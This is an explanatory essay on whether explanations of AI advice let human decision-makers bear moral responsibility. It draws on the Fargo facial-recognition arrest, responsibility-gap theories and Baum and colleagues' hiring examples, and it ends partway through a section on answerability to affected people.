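# Whether explainability enables human responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

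## What responsibility requires and why AI advice unsettles it

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a given output. People in hiring, medicine, lending and public administration now decide many cases using advice from AI systems whose workings they cannot understand. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether explaining the advice enables the person making the decision to be responsible for it, because they disagree about what responsibility is and what explanations can do.

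In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,900 kilometres away. The lead came from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had run photographs from suspects' fake identity cards through facial recognition software. The Jerusalem Post reported that Clearview AI sold the software. Fargo's police chief later admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs, according to MPR News's *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A fake card can carry the face of someone uninvolved in the fraud, so the match did not show that Lipps had used the card. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dismissed the charges.

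Who is responsible? The detectives chose to pursue Lipps, though they were mistaken about what the software had compared. West Fargo's police ran the search, but they say that they shared the result at Fargo's request and never had enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Nothing in the chief's account implies that the software misread the photograph. Lipps sued the city and a detective (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026), and the city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, 2026). In a similar Kentucky case, a judge let the suit against a detective go ahead and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*,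 2026).

Courts can settle who is liable, but who deserves blame and who owes Lipps an account of what happened are moral questions. They arise whenever one person (the decision-maker) makes the final decision about another (the affected person) after receiving an AI system's advice.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she meets two conditions. The control condition requires enough control over what she does. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that she know, or be able to know, what she is doing and what it may lead to. Both go back to Aristotle, who argued in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an action is voluntary when its origin lies in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily, and neither does a man who fires a catapult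 when he only meant to show how it works.

One traditional view equates control with the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged it in 1969 with the example of Jones, who decides on his own to do something while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew on such cases for an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* ranks as the most influential of its kind. On their account, a person needs "guidance control", which means her behaviour must come from a mental process that is her own and responsive to reasons, including moral ones. Someone under hypnosis lacks it because she would act the same way whatever reasons there were. A loan officer who signs every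 recommendation unread is a harder case. She is free to stop, but while she works this way, nothing in an applicant's file affects what she does.

The knowledge condition has several parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) separates with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, it seems that he must be aware of what he is doing (starting a treadmill and not, say, switching on a light), what makes it wrong, its possible consequences, and some permissible alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements. For consequences, most require only that John could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They also disagree about whether he must have the relevant beliefs consciously in mind as he acts, or whether it is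 enough that he holds them without attending to them, or even that he could have acquired them.

Awareness also does not have to amount to knowledge in the strict sense. Gideon Rosen describes a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. Dorfman has no good grounds for believing that the powder is arsenic, so he does not know that it is, but he is no less to blame. By the same reasoning, a decision-maker who knowingly acts on a harmful recommendation cannot excuse herself by pointing out that she had no good grounds to trust the system.

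Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions for responsibility, but some regard knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. If knowledge is part of control, an explanation of AI advice that adds to what a decision-maker knows also gives her more control.

### Direct and indirect responsibility

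If John mistook the button for a light switch, he is not directly to blame for Mary's injury, because he did not know what he was doing. But he may have thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign that warned about the treadmill. Holly Smith calls such a lapse a "benighting act", meaning an earlier act or omission through which a person causes her own ignorance. If John is to blame for the lapse, most philosophers also hold him to blame for the injury, but only indirectly, through his negligence. Aristotle also recognised this kind of blame, noting that lawmakers double the penalty for an offence committed while drunk because the offender could have stayed sober.

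Indirect responsibility is probably the more important kind when AI advice goes wrong, because the decision-maker seldom knows at the time that the advice is bad. The Fargo detectives believed that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs. They would have learned otherwise if they had asked West Fargo which images it had run, and if they should have asked, their ignorance does not excuse them.

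Michael Zimmerman and Rosen have pressed a difficulty with this reasoning. Failing to ask is itself an omission, and a person is to blame for it only if she meets the knowledge condition for that omission too. If it never occurred to her that she should ask, she is to blame only if that ignorance was her own fault, and the same test applies to whatever led to it. Zimmerman and Rosen conclude that blame must trace back to something she did while believing it was wrong. Since people rarely act that way, most blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unjustified.

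Most philosophers reject the conclusion, though they disagree about where the argument fails. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable when it comes from faults such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy replies that someone who does not see these traits in herself as faults has no reason, from her own point of view, to correct them. Alexander Guerrero argues instead that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if her uncertainty is nobody's fault. His argument fits AI advice well, because a decision-maker who knows that a system sometimes errs, but cannot tell when, is in much the same position.

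### Blame, reasons and future duties

So far "responsible" has meant open to blame or praise. Philosophers call responsibility in this sense accountability. Gary Watson introduced the term to mark off the practice of making demands on people, and responding adversely when they fail to comply, from the more modest judgement that an action reflects someone's character and values. Answerability is something else: a person is answerable for a decision if others can rightly ask her to give reasons for it. (David Shoemaker, Angela Smith and Derk Pereboom each use the word somewhat differently in their theories, but the demand for reasons is the ordinary core of it.)

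People who owe an explanation for a decision often deserve blame for it too, but not always. If a doctor makes a reasonable mistake, for example, she owes the patient an account of her thinking but doesn't deserve blame. A doctor whose only defence is that she prescribed whatever a program suggested may deserve blame for having no other reason.

Accountability concerns what someone has already done, and answerability mostly does too. Responsibility can also concern what someone should do in the future. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes liability for past actions, a duty of care for a task, and an obligation to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. Buddeberg holds that this last obligation applies both before and after the act. People can act on forward-looking duties before anyone has assigned blame.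 For example, in March 2026, with a lawsuit in prospect, Fargo's police chief barred detectives from using other departments' facial recognition and announced training in how to read facial recognition results.

### How the responsibility gap entered the debate

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) applied the two conditions to machines that learn. He observed that people traditionally divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for harm that results when she follows the manual, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from it. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

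Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this division. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by these records. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can answer that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. An adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor raises the same problem. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, yet have had no way to predict this failure. Nobody has enough control over such behaviour to take responsibility for it. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by doing without learning machines, but he thought that unrealistic.

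In a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, Matthias rejected the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every output. The designers intended the software for places without an experienced pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He added that supervision is impossible whenever a machine has an informational advantage over its operator. That is too strong as a description of current practice, since hospitals and banks do pair AI systems with trained staff. But advice is most useful when it draws on something the decision-maker could not have worked out alone, which also makes it hard for her to check.

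*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a similar impasse over autonomous weapons. Suppose an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could not foresee. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, she would be blamed for something she did not control. Sparrow argues that blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it, and that they can punish only something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not responsible agents. Since a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths in it, he concludes that armies should not deploy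 these weapons.

Sparrow extended the problem, in passing, to cases in which a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because an AI system has sorted radar signals into friends and foes and displayed them as icons on a screen. If the icons are wrong, is the pilot still responsible? AI advice raises the same question everywhere, though the pilot has far less time to think.

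A responsibility gap, as the term is now used, is a harm involving AI for which it seems that someone should be responsible, although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva 2024) defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we have strong intuitions that we should assign. A sceptic can therefore deny that there is a gap either by finding someone who meets the conditions or by rejecting the intuition that someone should be responsible.

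### Four gaps and many hands

Matthias and Sparrow focused mainly on blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI threatens four forms of responsibility, for different reasons.

In a culpability gap, everyone who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. One example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Such gaps weaken the incentive to take care and make victims less likely to receive compensation.

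A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from a system that neither she nor its designers understand. Despite the name, this gap is a loss of answerability, not of liability to blame.

The public accountability gap concerns officials' duty to explain themselves to citizens and to bodies that can judge them. As agencies automate, discretion moves from caseworkers to software engineers and data analysts, often at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not say why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some US states had failed.

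The active responsibility gap concerns future-directed responsibility. It arises when people fail to see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or will to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern. Another is a soldier who knows the law of war but has too little training on a new weapon, or too little resolve, to withstand pressure to misuse it.

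Several of these gaps arise from what Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens described as "the problem of many hands". When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it can be hard or impossible to find one who is responsible for the whole. Government departments and companies had this problem long before they had computers, but AI adds more contributors. A single automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, several software suppliers, other drivers whose journeys supplied training data, a licensing agency and a regulator. In public administration, records pass between agencies that each add to them, and a citizen who finds an error may not know whom to ask.

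When many people contribute to a decision, someone may still be at fault. Several people may each be partly to blame, or one may have had a clear duty to check. This problem of many hands also differs from opacity, because making the software more intelligible would not by itself show a citizen which office had entered the wrong figure. For reasons like this, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that explainable AI alone could close all four responsibility gaps.

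### When the system advises and a person decides

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to her. When she decides each case in this way, there is a "human in the loop". This seems to close the gap because she is free to refuse the advice. According to Buddeberg, the person in this role must understand the proposed decision, be familiar enough with how the system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of the case, and have time for a proper review. Buddeberg argues that if nobody can understand why a system reached its conclusion, a human intermediary cannot justify the conclusion either. At best, the intermediary can explain what people meant to achieve by using the system.

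Systems that nobody can follow in this way are called black boxes. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how one leads to the other. Matthias contrasted older expert systems, whose rules a programmer could read and correct, with neural networks, which store what they have learned as a large matrix of numerical weights. Nobody can look up a fact or a rule in the matrix, so people have to test the network to infer what it has learned. Secrecy can have the same effect when a company understands its product but keeps the details from the people who use it.

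Some developers have responded by building models simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Others use a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered most to a black box's output after it has been given. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Language models can also write reasons for a recommendation in ordinary prose.

Not all of these would have helped in Fargo. A picture of the facial features behind the match would probably have made the detectives more confident without correcting their mistake. They needed to know which photograph West Fargo had submitted, and a one-line note could have identified it. So the content of an explanation matters, as well as whether one is given.

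The claim that explainability "enables" responsibility can mean at least three things. An explanation might be necessary, so that a decision-maker cannot be responsible for acting on AI advice without one. It might be sufficient, so that a decision-maker who has one and is free to accept or reject the advice needs nothing else to be responsible. Or it might merely help, by making it easier to meet conditions for responsibility that she could also meet in some other way. Each claim can be true of one sense of responsibility and false of another, so we need to assess all three separately for her accountability, her answerability, and her duty to prevent harm in the next case.

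## The view that explanations let decision-makers know what they are doing

The knowledge condition offers the most direct route from explanation to responsibility. If a decision-maker does not know why a system recommends something, she may not know what she is doing when she follows the recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, build a detailed argument on this thought. Their main concern is accountability. The argument goes roughly as follows:

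1. When a high-stakes decision made with the help of AI wrongs someone, some person should be open to blame for it.
2. If an AI system makes the decision alone, nobody is directly responsible for it, and often no developer or buyer is indirectly responsible either.
3. So in many high-stakes cases, a human in the loop should make the final decision.
4. She is directly responsible for that decision only if she is in a position to know it under the descriptions that matter.
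5. Without an explanation of the system's advice, she is often not in that position.
6. So she often needs an explanation in order to be responsible.

They add that the most suitable kind of explanation is a reason explanation, which gives the considerations the system relied on, much as a human adviser would give her reasons.

### Why someone should be open to blame

The main example concerns Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman applying for a management post. If Herbert turned April down because of her race and gender, she could rightly blame him. But suppose the company has automated its hiring, and the system ranks her last because of her race and gender. No person has rejected her, so it is unclear whom she could blame.

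One reason to want someone to blame is that blame and the threat of legal penalties make people careful. Baum and colleagues argue that the incentives of the system's maker are not enough to prevent bias, because nobody has an incentive to prevent a bias that nobody can foresee. And if only the maker can be blamed, many companies can use the product carelessly for as long as it stays on the market. Blaming people who do not meet the conditions for responsibility might also make them careful, but it would be unjust. It would probably also work less well, since someone who cannot tell which decisions are discriminatory will struggle to avoid them.

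The other reason is justice. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, whom a natural disaster has harmed. If the responsibility gap stays open, the two women are in the same moral position, because each has suffered a harm for which nobody is to blame. Yet April, unlike Berta, was harmed by a system that many people took part in setting up and using. Intuitively, she should be able to resent someone, and to demand an apology and amends. Baum and colleagues think it would help if someone were answerable to her and could state the reasons for the decision and regret it, but that this would not be enough, because discrimination calls for resentment as well as an explanation.

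Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that blame deserves this protection, arguing that blaming has well-documented harms and that people can pursue justice without punishment. The argument from incentives does little to answer this, because other arrangements can also make people careful. Baum and colleagues themselves mention making an owner pay for damage whether or not she was at fault. They also allow that compensation might sometimes justify leaving a victim with nobody to blame. So the case for having a blameworthy person, and not just a careful company and a compensated victim, rests mainly on the comparison between April and Berta.

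### Why the makers and buyers may not be to blame

April might blame the people who built, certified or bought the system. Baum and colleagues accept that these people are sometimes indirectly responsible, but think this approach often fails, partly because of the problem of many hands.

The harm may also have been unforeseeable. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of features. Developers often have no data on traits such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily check for bias based on those traits, and good overall statistics can hide it. Or the developers may have known that some bias would remain but built the least biased system possible. If it also discriminates less than human managers do, it is hard to see what the developers or buyers did wrong.

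Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, object to treating the problem of many hands as a responsibility gap. Their example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes too. It was very hard to work out each person's share of the blame, but several people were certainly to blame. The objection is fair, so premise 2 has to rest on cases where nobody could have foreseen the harm or built a better system.

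Even then, some philosophers deny that any responsibility is missing. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that harms caused by such machines are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the important question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) calls the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and proposes worrying about gaps in control instead. On their view, if the hiring system really was the best available and its risks were acceptable, nobody is to blame for the harm to April, just as nobody is to blame for the harm to Berta. Baum and colleagues have no argument against this beyond the intuition that the two cases differ.

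Premise 3 also faces a difficulty if the best-available system discriminates less than Herbert does. Giving him the final say could then lead to more discrimination, just so that there is someone to blame for it. Baum and colleagues accept a version of this point for driverless cars. If the cars were clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left too little time to hand over control with an explanation, it might be right to leave the gap open. They say the same of trivial decisions, such as which film a streaming service recommends, but they expect few such exceptions and exclude autonomous weapons because they think the stakes are too high. Hiring is neither urgent nor trivial, so Herbert has time to consider an explanation, and he could in principle keep the system's good advice while rejecting the bad. Whether people manage this in practice has to be tested by experiment.

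### A hidden bias

Baum and colleagues therefore give the final decision back to Herbert, who has always hired competently and now takes the system's recommendations into account. Because of a bias against Black women, the system recommends rejecting April, and Herbert rejects her. The system is accredited, so he has good reason to believe that it has no such bias. His ignorance is not his fault, so he is not indirectly responsible for the discrimination. If he is responsible at all, he must be directly responsible.

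To decide whether he is, Baum and colleagues draw on Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson's idea that a single action can have many descriptions. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on a light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Her one action counts as flipping a switch, turning on a light and electrocuting someone. She may be responsible for it under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "electrocuting the neighbour", because she had no way of knowing she was doing that. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for rejecting her.

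An explanation could change this. If it shows that the system marked April down for her race and gender, Herbert can know that following the advice would be discrimination, and he is to blame if he follows it anyway. Leaving the explanation unread would not excuse him, because he would still be in a position to know.

Real systems more often discriminate through proxies, which are seemingly neutral facts that correlate with race or gender. The explanation might list April's college, hobbies and postcode. Herbert could notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and then check how the system rated candidates with otherwise similar profiles. He might still be unsure, but he could know that following the advice "may very well be discriminatory". Baum and colleagues seem to regard that as enough, or nearly enough, for responsibility. They admit that the explanation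 would not help if Herbert had never heard that algorithms can discriminate in this way. In that case, the blame might fall on whoever failed to prepare him for the job.

Eva Schmidt, one of the paper's four authors, gives a shorter version of the argument in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, where she says that people are not responsible for a decision if they were unaware of its "potential moral implications". The word "potential" makes this requirement much easier to meet. An explanation that reveals even a possible wrong gives Herbert a chance to avoid it, and leaves him open to blame if he does not take that chance.

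### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system then recommends three other people. Herbert knows that a trustworthy organisation has certified the system as reliable, but also that such systems can have hidden faults or biases.

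The system may be wrong, or it may have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, for instance that applicants with April's mix of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Since Herbert cannot tell which is true, he cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary either way. He does not know whether rejecting April would wrong her or keeping her in the running would harm the company. Even a manager who wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable could not tell which choice would do it. Baum and colleagues hold that a person in this position is not directly responsible for what he decides, because he cannot direct his decisions towards his goals, good or bad.

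They argue that this creates a dilemma for all unexplained advice. If the system agrees with Herbert, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the advice is pointless because it makes no difference to his decision. If the system disagrees with him and his reasons are not conclusive, the advice could improve his decision, but it also takes away the knowledge he needs to be responsible for it, and bearing that responsibility was the reason for having a human in the loop.

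They suggest that the same case may also threaten the control condition. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a responsible person must be able to recognise and act on the reasons that bear on her choice, and Herbert has no access to the system's reasons. He also has a professional duty to find the best candidate fairly, but it is hard to blame him for failing in a duty he had no means to fulfil.

Both halves of the dilemma are open to objection. The system is useful when it agrees with Herbert, because a second assessment that reaches the same result gives him more reason to trust his own. Disagreement is useful too, even without an explanation, because it gives him a reason to look again. He could reread April's references, interview her again or ask a colleague. Mishra's Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, compares a doctor's disagreement with a diagnostic system to a disagreement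 between two doctors. A colleague's disagreement gives a doctor some evidence that her own thinking has gone wrong. Some philosophers hold that she should then become less confident in her diagnosis if the colleague is as reliable as she is, while others hold that she may remain as confident as before. A doctor who follows either policy for good reasons is not deciding arbitrarily. Baum and colleagues also concede that a good track record, either the system's or Herbert's, can sometimes settle the disagreement, though they point out that such records are hard to establish in hiring.

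Mishra's main example is a system that diagnoses childhood diseases and highlights the parts of a patient's record that led to the diagnosis. The highlights are a kind of explanation, but the doctor still has to decide how far they should change her trust in the system, how reliable the system is compared with her, and how much weight to give its advice as a result. If she gets one of these wrong and the patient suffers, Mishra thinks she may be to blame, depending on whether her ignorance was her own fault. So a doctor can have an explanation and still use the advice irresponsibly.

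The dilemma is strongest when Herbert has considered everything he can find out, has no track record to rely on and still cannot choose. An explanation may then be the only thing that would give him a reason to decide either way.

### What it means for a system to have a reason

Philosophers distinguish between normative and motivating reasons for acting. A normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of an action or against it. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acts on because it seems to her to favour the action, whether or not it is true. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who eats spinach because he thinks it is a good source of iron. They say it is not, so being a good source of iron cannot be a normative reason for eating spinach, but his mistaken belief still explains why he eats it. When a person's thinking goes well, her motivating reasons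 match the normative ones.

Baum and colleagues want explanations of AI advice to give the system's motivating reasons, meaning the considerations it relied on. If Herbert were given only a list of good reasons for rejecting April, he would not know whether the system had relied on any of them. If he learns which considerations it did use, he can check whether they are true and whether they support the advice.

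Baum and colleagues use "motivating reason" in a functional sense, so software can have one even if nothing seems to it to be the case. A system has a motivating reason if some piece of information plays a certain role in determining its output. For example, if information about April's work experience leads the system to rank her higher, that information functions as a reason in her favour, whether or not the system is aware of it. The explanation must name information that actually contributed to the advice, not give a plausible story made up afterwards. But it can leave a great deal out, just as people usually mention only one or two of the considerations that moved them. Whether existing methods can produce such explanations is a separate, technical question.

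The system's explanation lets Herbert work out what kind of disagreement he has with it. The disagreement may be about the facts. If he thinks April has more experience than her rivals and the explanation shows that the system registered less, he can check her file. Or it may be only about how the facts bear on the decision. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a variant in which April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and also as a sign of poor character, so the bribe counts against her. Herbert, whom they describe here as a man of low moral character, agrees that the degree is worthless but sees the bribe as a sign of rich and useful connections, which is a reason to hire her. Once he knows how the system used the fact, he can keep his view or change it, and he is responsible either way.

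Baum and colleagues contrast this with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to different advice. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale, he cannot tell whether the system treated the bribe as cancelling a reason for hiring her, as a reason against hiring her, or as both. This matters to him because he agrees that the bribe cancelled a reason for hiring her but disagrees that it was a reason against.

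Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, takes a related approach, using Daniel Dennett's theory of when it makes sense to explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Zerilli notes that people generally give reasons for decisions in these terms, even for official, high-stakes decisions. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum and colleagues are mistaken. In one family of theories, a reason explanation identifies the states or dispositions that led someone to act. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in a black box could amount to taking something to *favour* a decision. In the other main family, a reason explanation shows what made a decision seem right from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives one should be able to answer further questions about this, and has to assume that the decision-maker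 has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff finds that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these requirements. People who receive "reasons" from a system may therefore expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily.

This probably matters very little in the hidden-bias case. Herbert needs to know that April's race or postcode lowered her ranking, and he can learn this from a purely causal explanation. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the distinction between motivating reasons and merely explanatory ones. If John acts because his friend Peter has betrayed him, the betrayal is John's motivating reason, while John's knowledge of it is a merely explanatory reason. Similarly, April's postcode can explain the advice even if the system never treated the postcode as a reason.

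Graff's objection is stronger in the bribery case, where the explanation is supposed to tell Herbert that the system counts the bribe against April because it shows a lack of integrity. This would explain why the fact matters, which Graff says a black box cannot do. Without that information, Herbert would learn that the bribe lowered April's ranking and by how much, but he would have to guess why. He could still check the fact and decide for himself how much it should count. The functional sense of "reason" is enough for that, but it makes reason explanations much more like ordinary causal ones.

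In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and two co-authors have since defended the idea that AI systems have reasons. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's output by its practical reasons. The 2022 paper contains a similar thought, that a system which works well responds reliably to facts that are normative reasons, so its good advice is not just luck. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining neural networks with reasons*, are trying to develop a method for interpreting neural networks in these terms.

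Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the same distinction to argue against relying on explanations. They say that post-hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but do not, and that people need only normative reasons to judge whether a decision was right. They compare this to an appeal court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what actually motivated her. On this view, Herbert should ask whether good reasons support rejecting April, and he can do so without knowing how the system reached its advice.

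This works for many decisions, but less well for discrimination. Suppose there are respectable reasons for rejecting April, but the system ranked her low because of her race. Even if a fair process might also have rejected her, she has a serious complaint about what produced the decision. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for judges, granting that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal however sound the judge's stated reasons were. So motivating reasons, or at least causes, do matter in the kind of case Baum and colleagues chose.

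### Knowingly taking a risk

A hunter who fires into a bush, knowing that someone may be behind it, is to blame if he hits someone, even though he did not know he was shooting a person. Herbert seems to be in a similar position when he follows advice that he knows may be biased and that he cannot check. Guerrero's view that people can be to blame for going ahead when they are unsure whether an act is permissible supports the same verdict. If this is right, a missing explanation does not always excuse a decision-maker, and it may even be part of what makes her decision reckless.

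Baum and colleagues could best reply that not every risk is reckless. Herbert could also discriminate without meaning to when he decides alone, so he cannot avoid the risk by ignoring the system. In the hidden-bias case, he has relied on a proper accreditation and has no particular reason to suspect the advice about April. Mishra, discussing doctors, suggests that blame depends on whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm. English negligence law uses a similar test, which is whether a professional using reasonable skill and care would have made the same error. Herbert passes this test if he relies on a well-tested system, but not if nobody has tested it or if he has heard complaints about it.

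Baum and colleagues could also say that a reckless Herbert is to blame for taking a risk, but not for discriminating. This is less convincing, since the hunter is to blame for the injury as well as his carelessness. It also fits badly with what they say about proxies. When the explanation lists April's college and postcode, Herbert learns only that the decision may well be discriminatory. If awareness of a serious risk makes him responsible there, it should also do so when it comes from another source, such as a news report about the same software. Baum and colleagues themselves point out that a human in the loop is well placed to notice bias across a system's many recommendations.

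Still, a general warning about the system is of limited use to Herbert. It gives him a reason to be careful with every application, but doesn't help him identify which rejections are unfair. An explanation can show him that something may be wrong with a particular rejection, which makes it easier for him to do the right thing and harder to claim that he took a reasonable risk.

### How much a decision-maker has to know

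Premise 4 may also be too strong. A manager who turns down every Black applicant because they "wouldn't fit in" is surely to blame, even if he has never thought of this as discrimination. Baum and colleagues can agree, because they require only that he be *in a position* to know what he is doing, and he could see that he is discriminating if he thought about it honestly.

Baum and colleagues leave open the harder question of which descriptions of an action a person needs to be in a position to know, adding that the person's role probably helps to settle it. But the result of their argument depends on the answer. Herbert cannot know that he is "discriminating against April", but in the disagreement case he does know that he is "rejecting a strong candidate on advice I cannot assess". If a personnel manager should not do that, he is open to blame for it with or without an explanation. April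 might reply that this is not the wrong she wants someone to own up to. Her reply has some force, since the argument from justice was about blame for discrimination, not for poor office practice.

The claim that Herbert is not responsible when he cannot tell who is right also implies that a doctor is not responsible for choosing between two treatments when the evidence for each is equally good. She does not know which treatment will help and which will harm, but she is responsible for her choice, even if she is not to blame when it turns out badly. Herbert's case differs mainly in that the information he lacks may already be inside a system his company uses. That is a reason to hold the people who gave him unexplained advice partly responsible, but a weaker reason to excuse him altogether.

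Baum and colleagues' claims for explanations vary in strength. In the hidden-bias case, they say only that explanations "facilitate" meeting the knowledge condition. They say that in many disagreements Herbert can bear direct responsibility "just in case" he has a suitable explanation, which in philosophical writing means if and only if. They are more modest about the whole proposal, calling a human in the loop with explanations one good way of securing responsibility, and perhaps the best or only way in some contexts.

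The "only if" half of the stronger claim is true at most in a narrow range of cases, where the decision-maker has no way other than an explanation to resolve a disagreement or discover a bias. To check for bias, Herbert could run April's application again under a different name and see whether the ranking changed. An employer can also change what the system is used for. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that what matters is being able to explain the *decision*, and that people can do this even with the support of an opaque system, provided they do more than check its outputs. A manager who assesses every candidate herself and uses the software only to look for applications she may have undervalued can be fully responsible for her shortlist without knowing how the software works.

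The "if" half also requires that Herbert know enough about algorithmic bias to see what the explanation implies, that he have the time and authority to reject the advice, and that the explanation be true. Under these conditions, the argument does show that an explanation can make Herbert accountable for a wrong he would otherwise have committed innocently, and that it helps him carry out his duty not to commit it. Baum and colleagues add in a footnote that the explanation also makes him answerable, because he can then tell April which reasons he took to justify the decision.

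## The view that affected people are owed reasons

Baum and colleagues treat answerability as a by-product. Once Herbert knows why the system ranked April last, he can be blamed for following its advice, and he can also tell her his reasons. By contrast, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that AI should be explainable mainly because the people it affects can rightly ask decision-makers for their reasons.

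### Responsibility to someone

Coeckelbergh starts from Aristotle's two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, and agrees that people who use black boxes often don't meet the second. Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument he is using. A judge who relies on software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, without knowing how it reached the estimate, does not know her instrument well enough and in that sense does not know what she is doing.

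But these conditions concern only the person who acts. That person is also responsible to someone, whom Coeckelbergh calls the "responsibility patient", using "patient" in the philosophical sense of someone acted on. This might be the defendant, a borrower whom a bank has refused, or a relative of a passenger killed in a crash that flight software helped to cause. A decision-maker who cannot tell the affected person why a decision was made fails in two ways, by not knowing what they are doing and by being unable to answer to that person.

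A person can fail in only one of these ways. If Herbert studies a full account of the ranking but doesn't share it with April, he meets the knowledge condition without giving her reasons. A benefits officer who takes over a departed colleague's files may be able to give a claimant good reasons for a decision she did not make.

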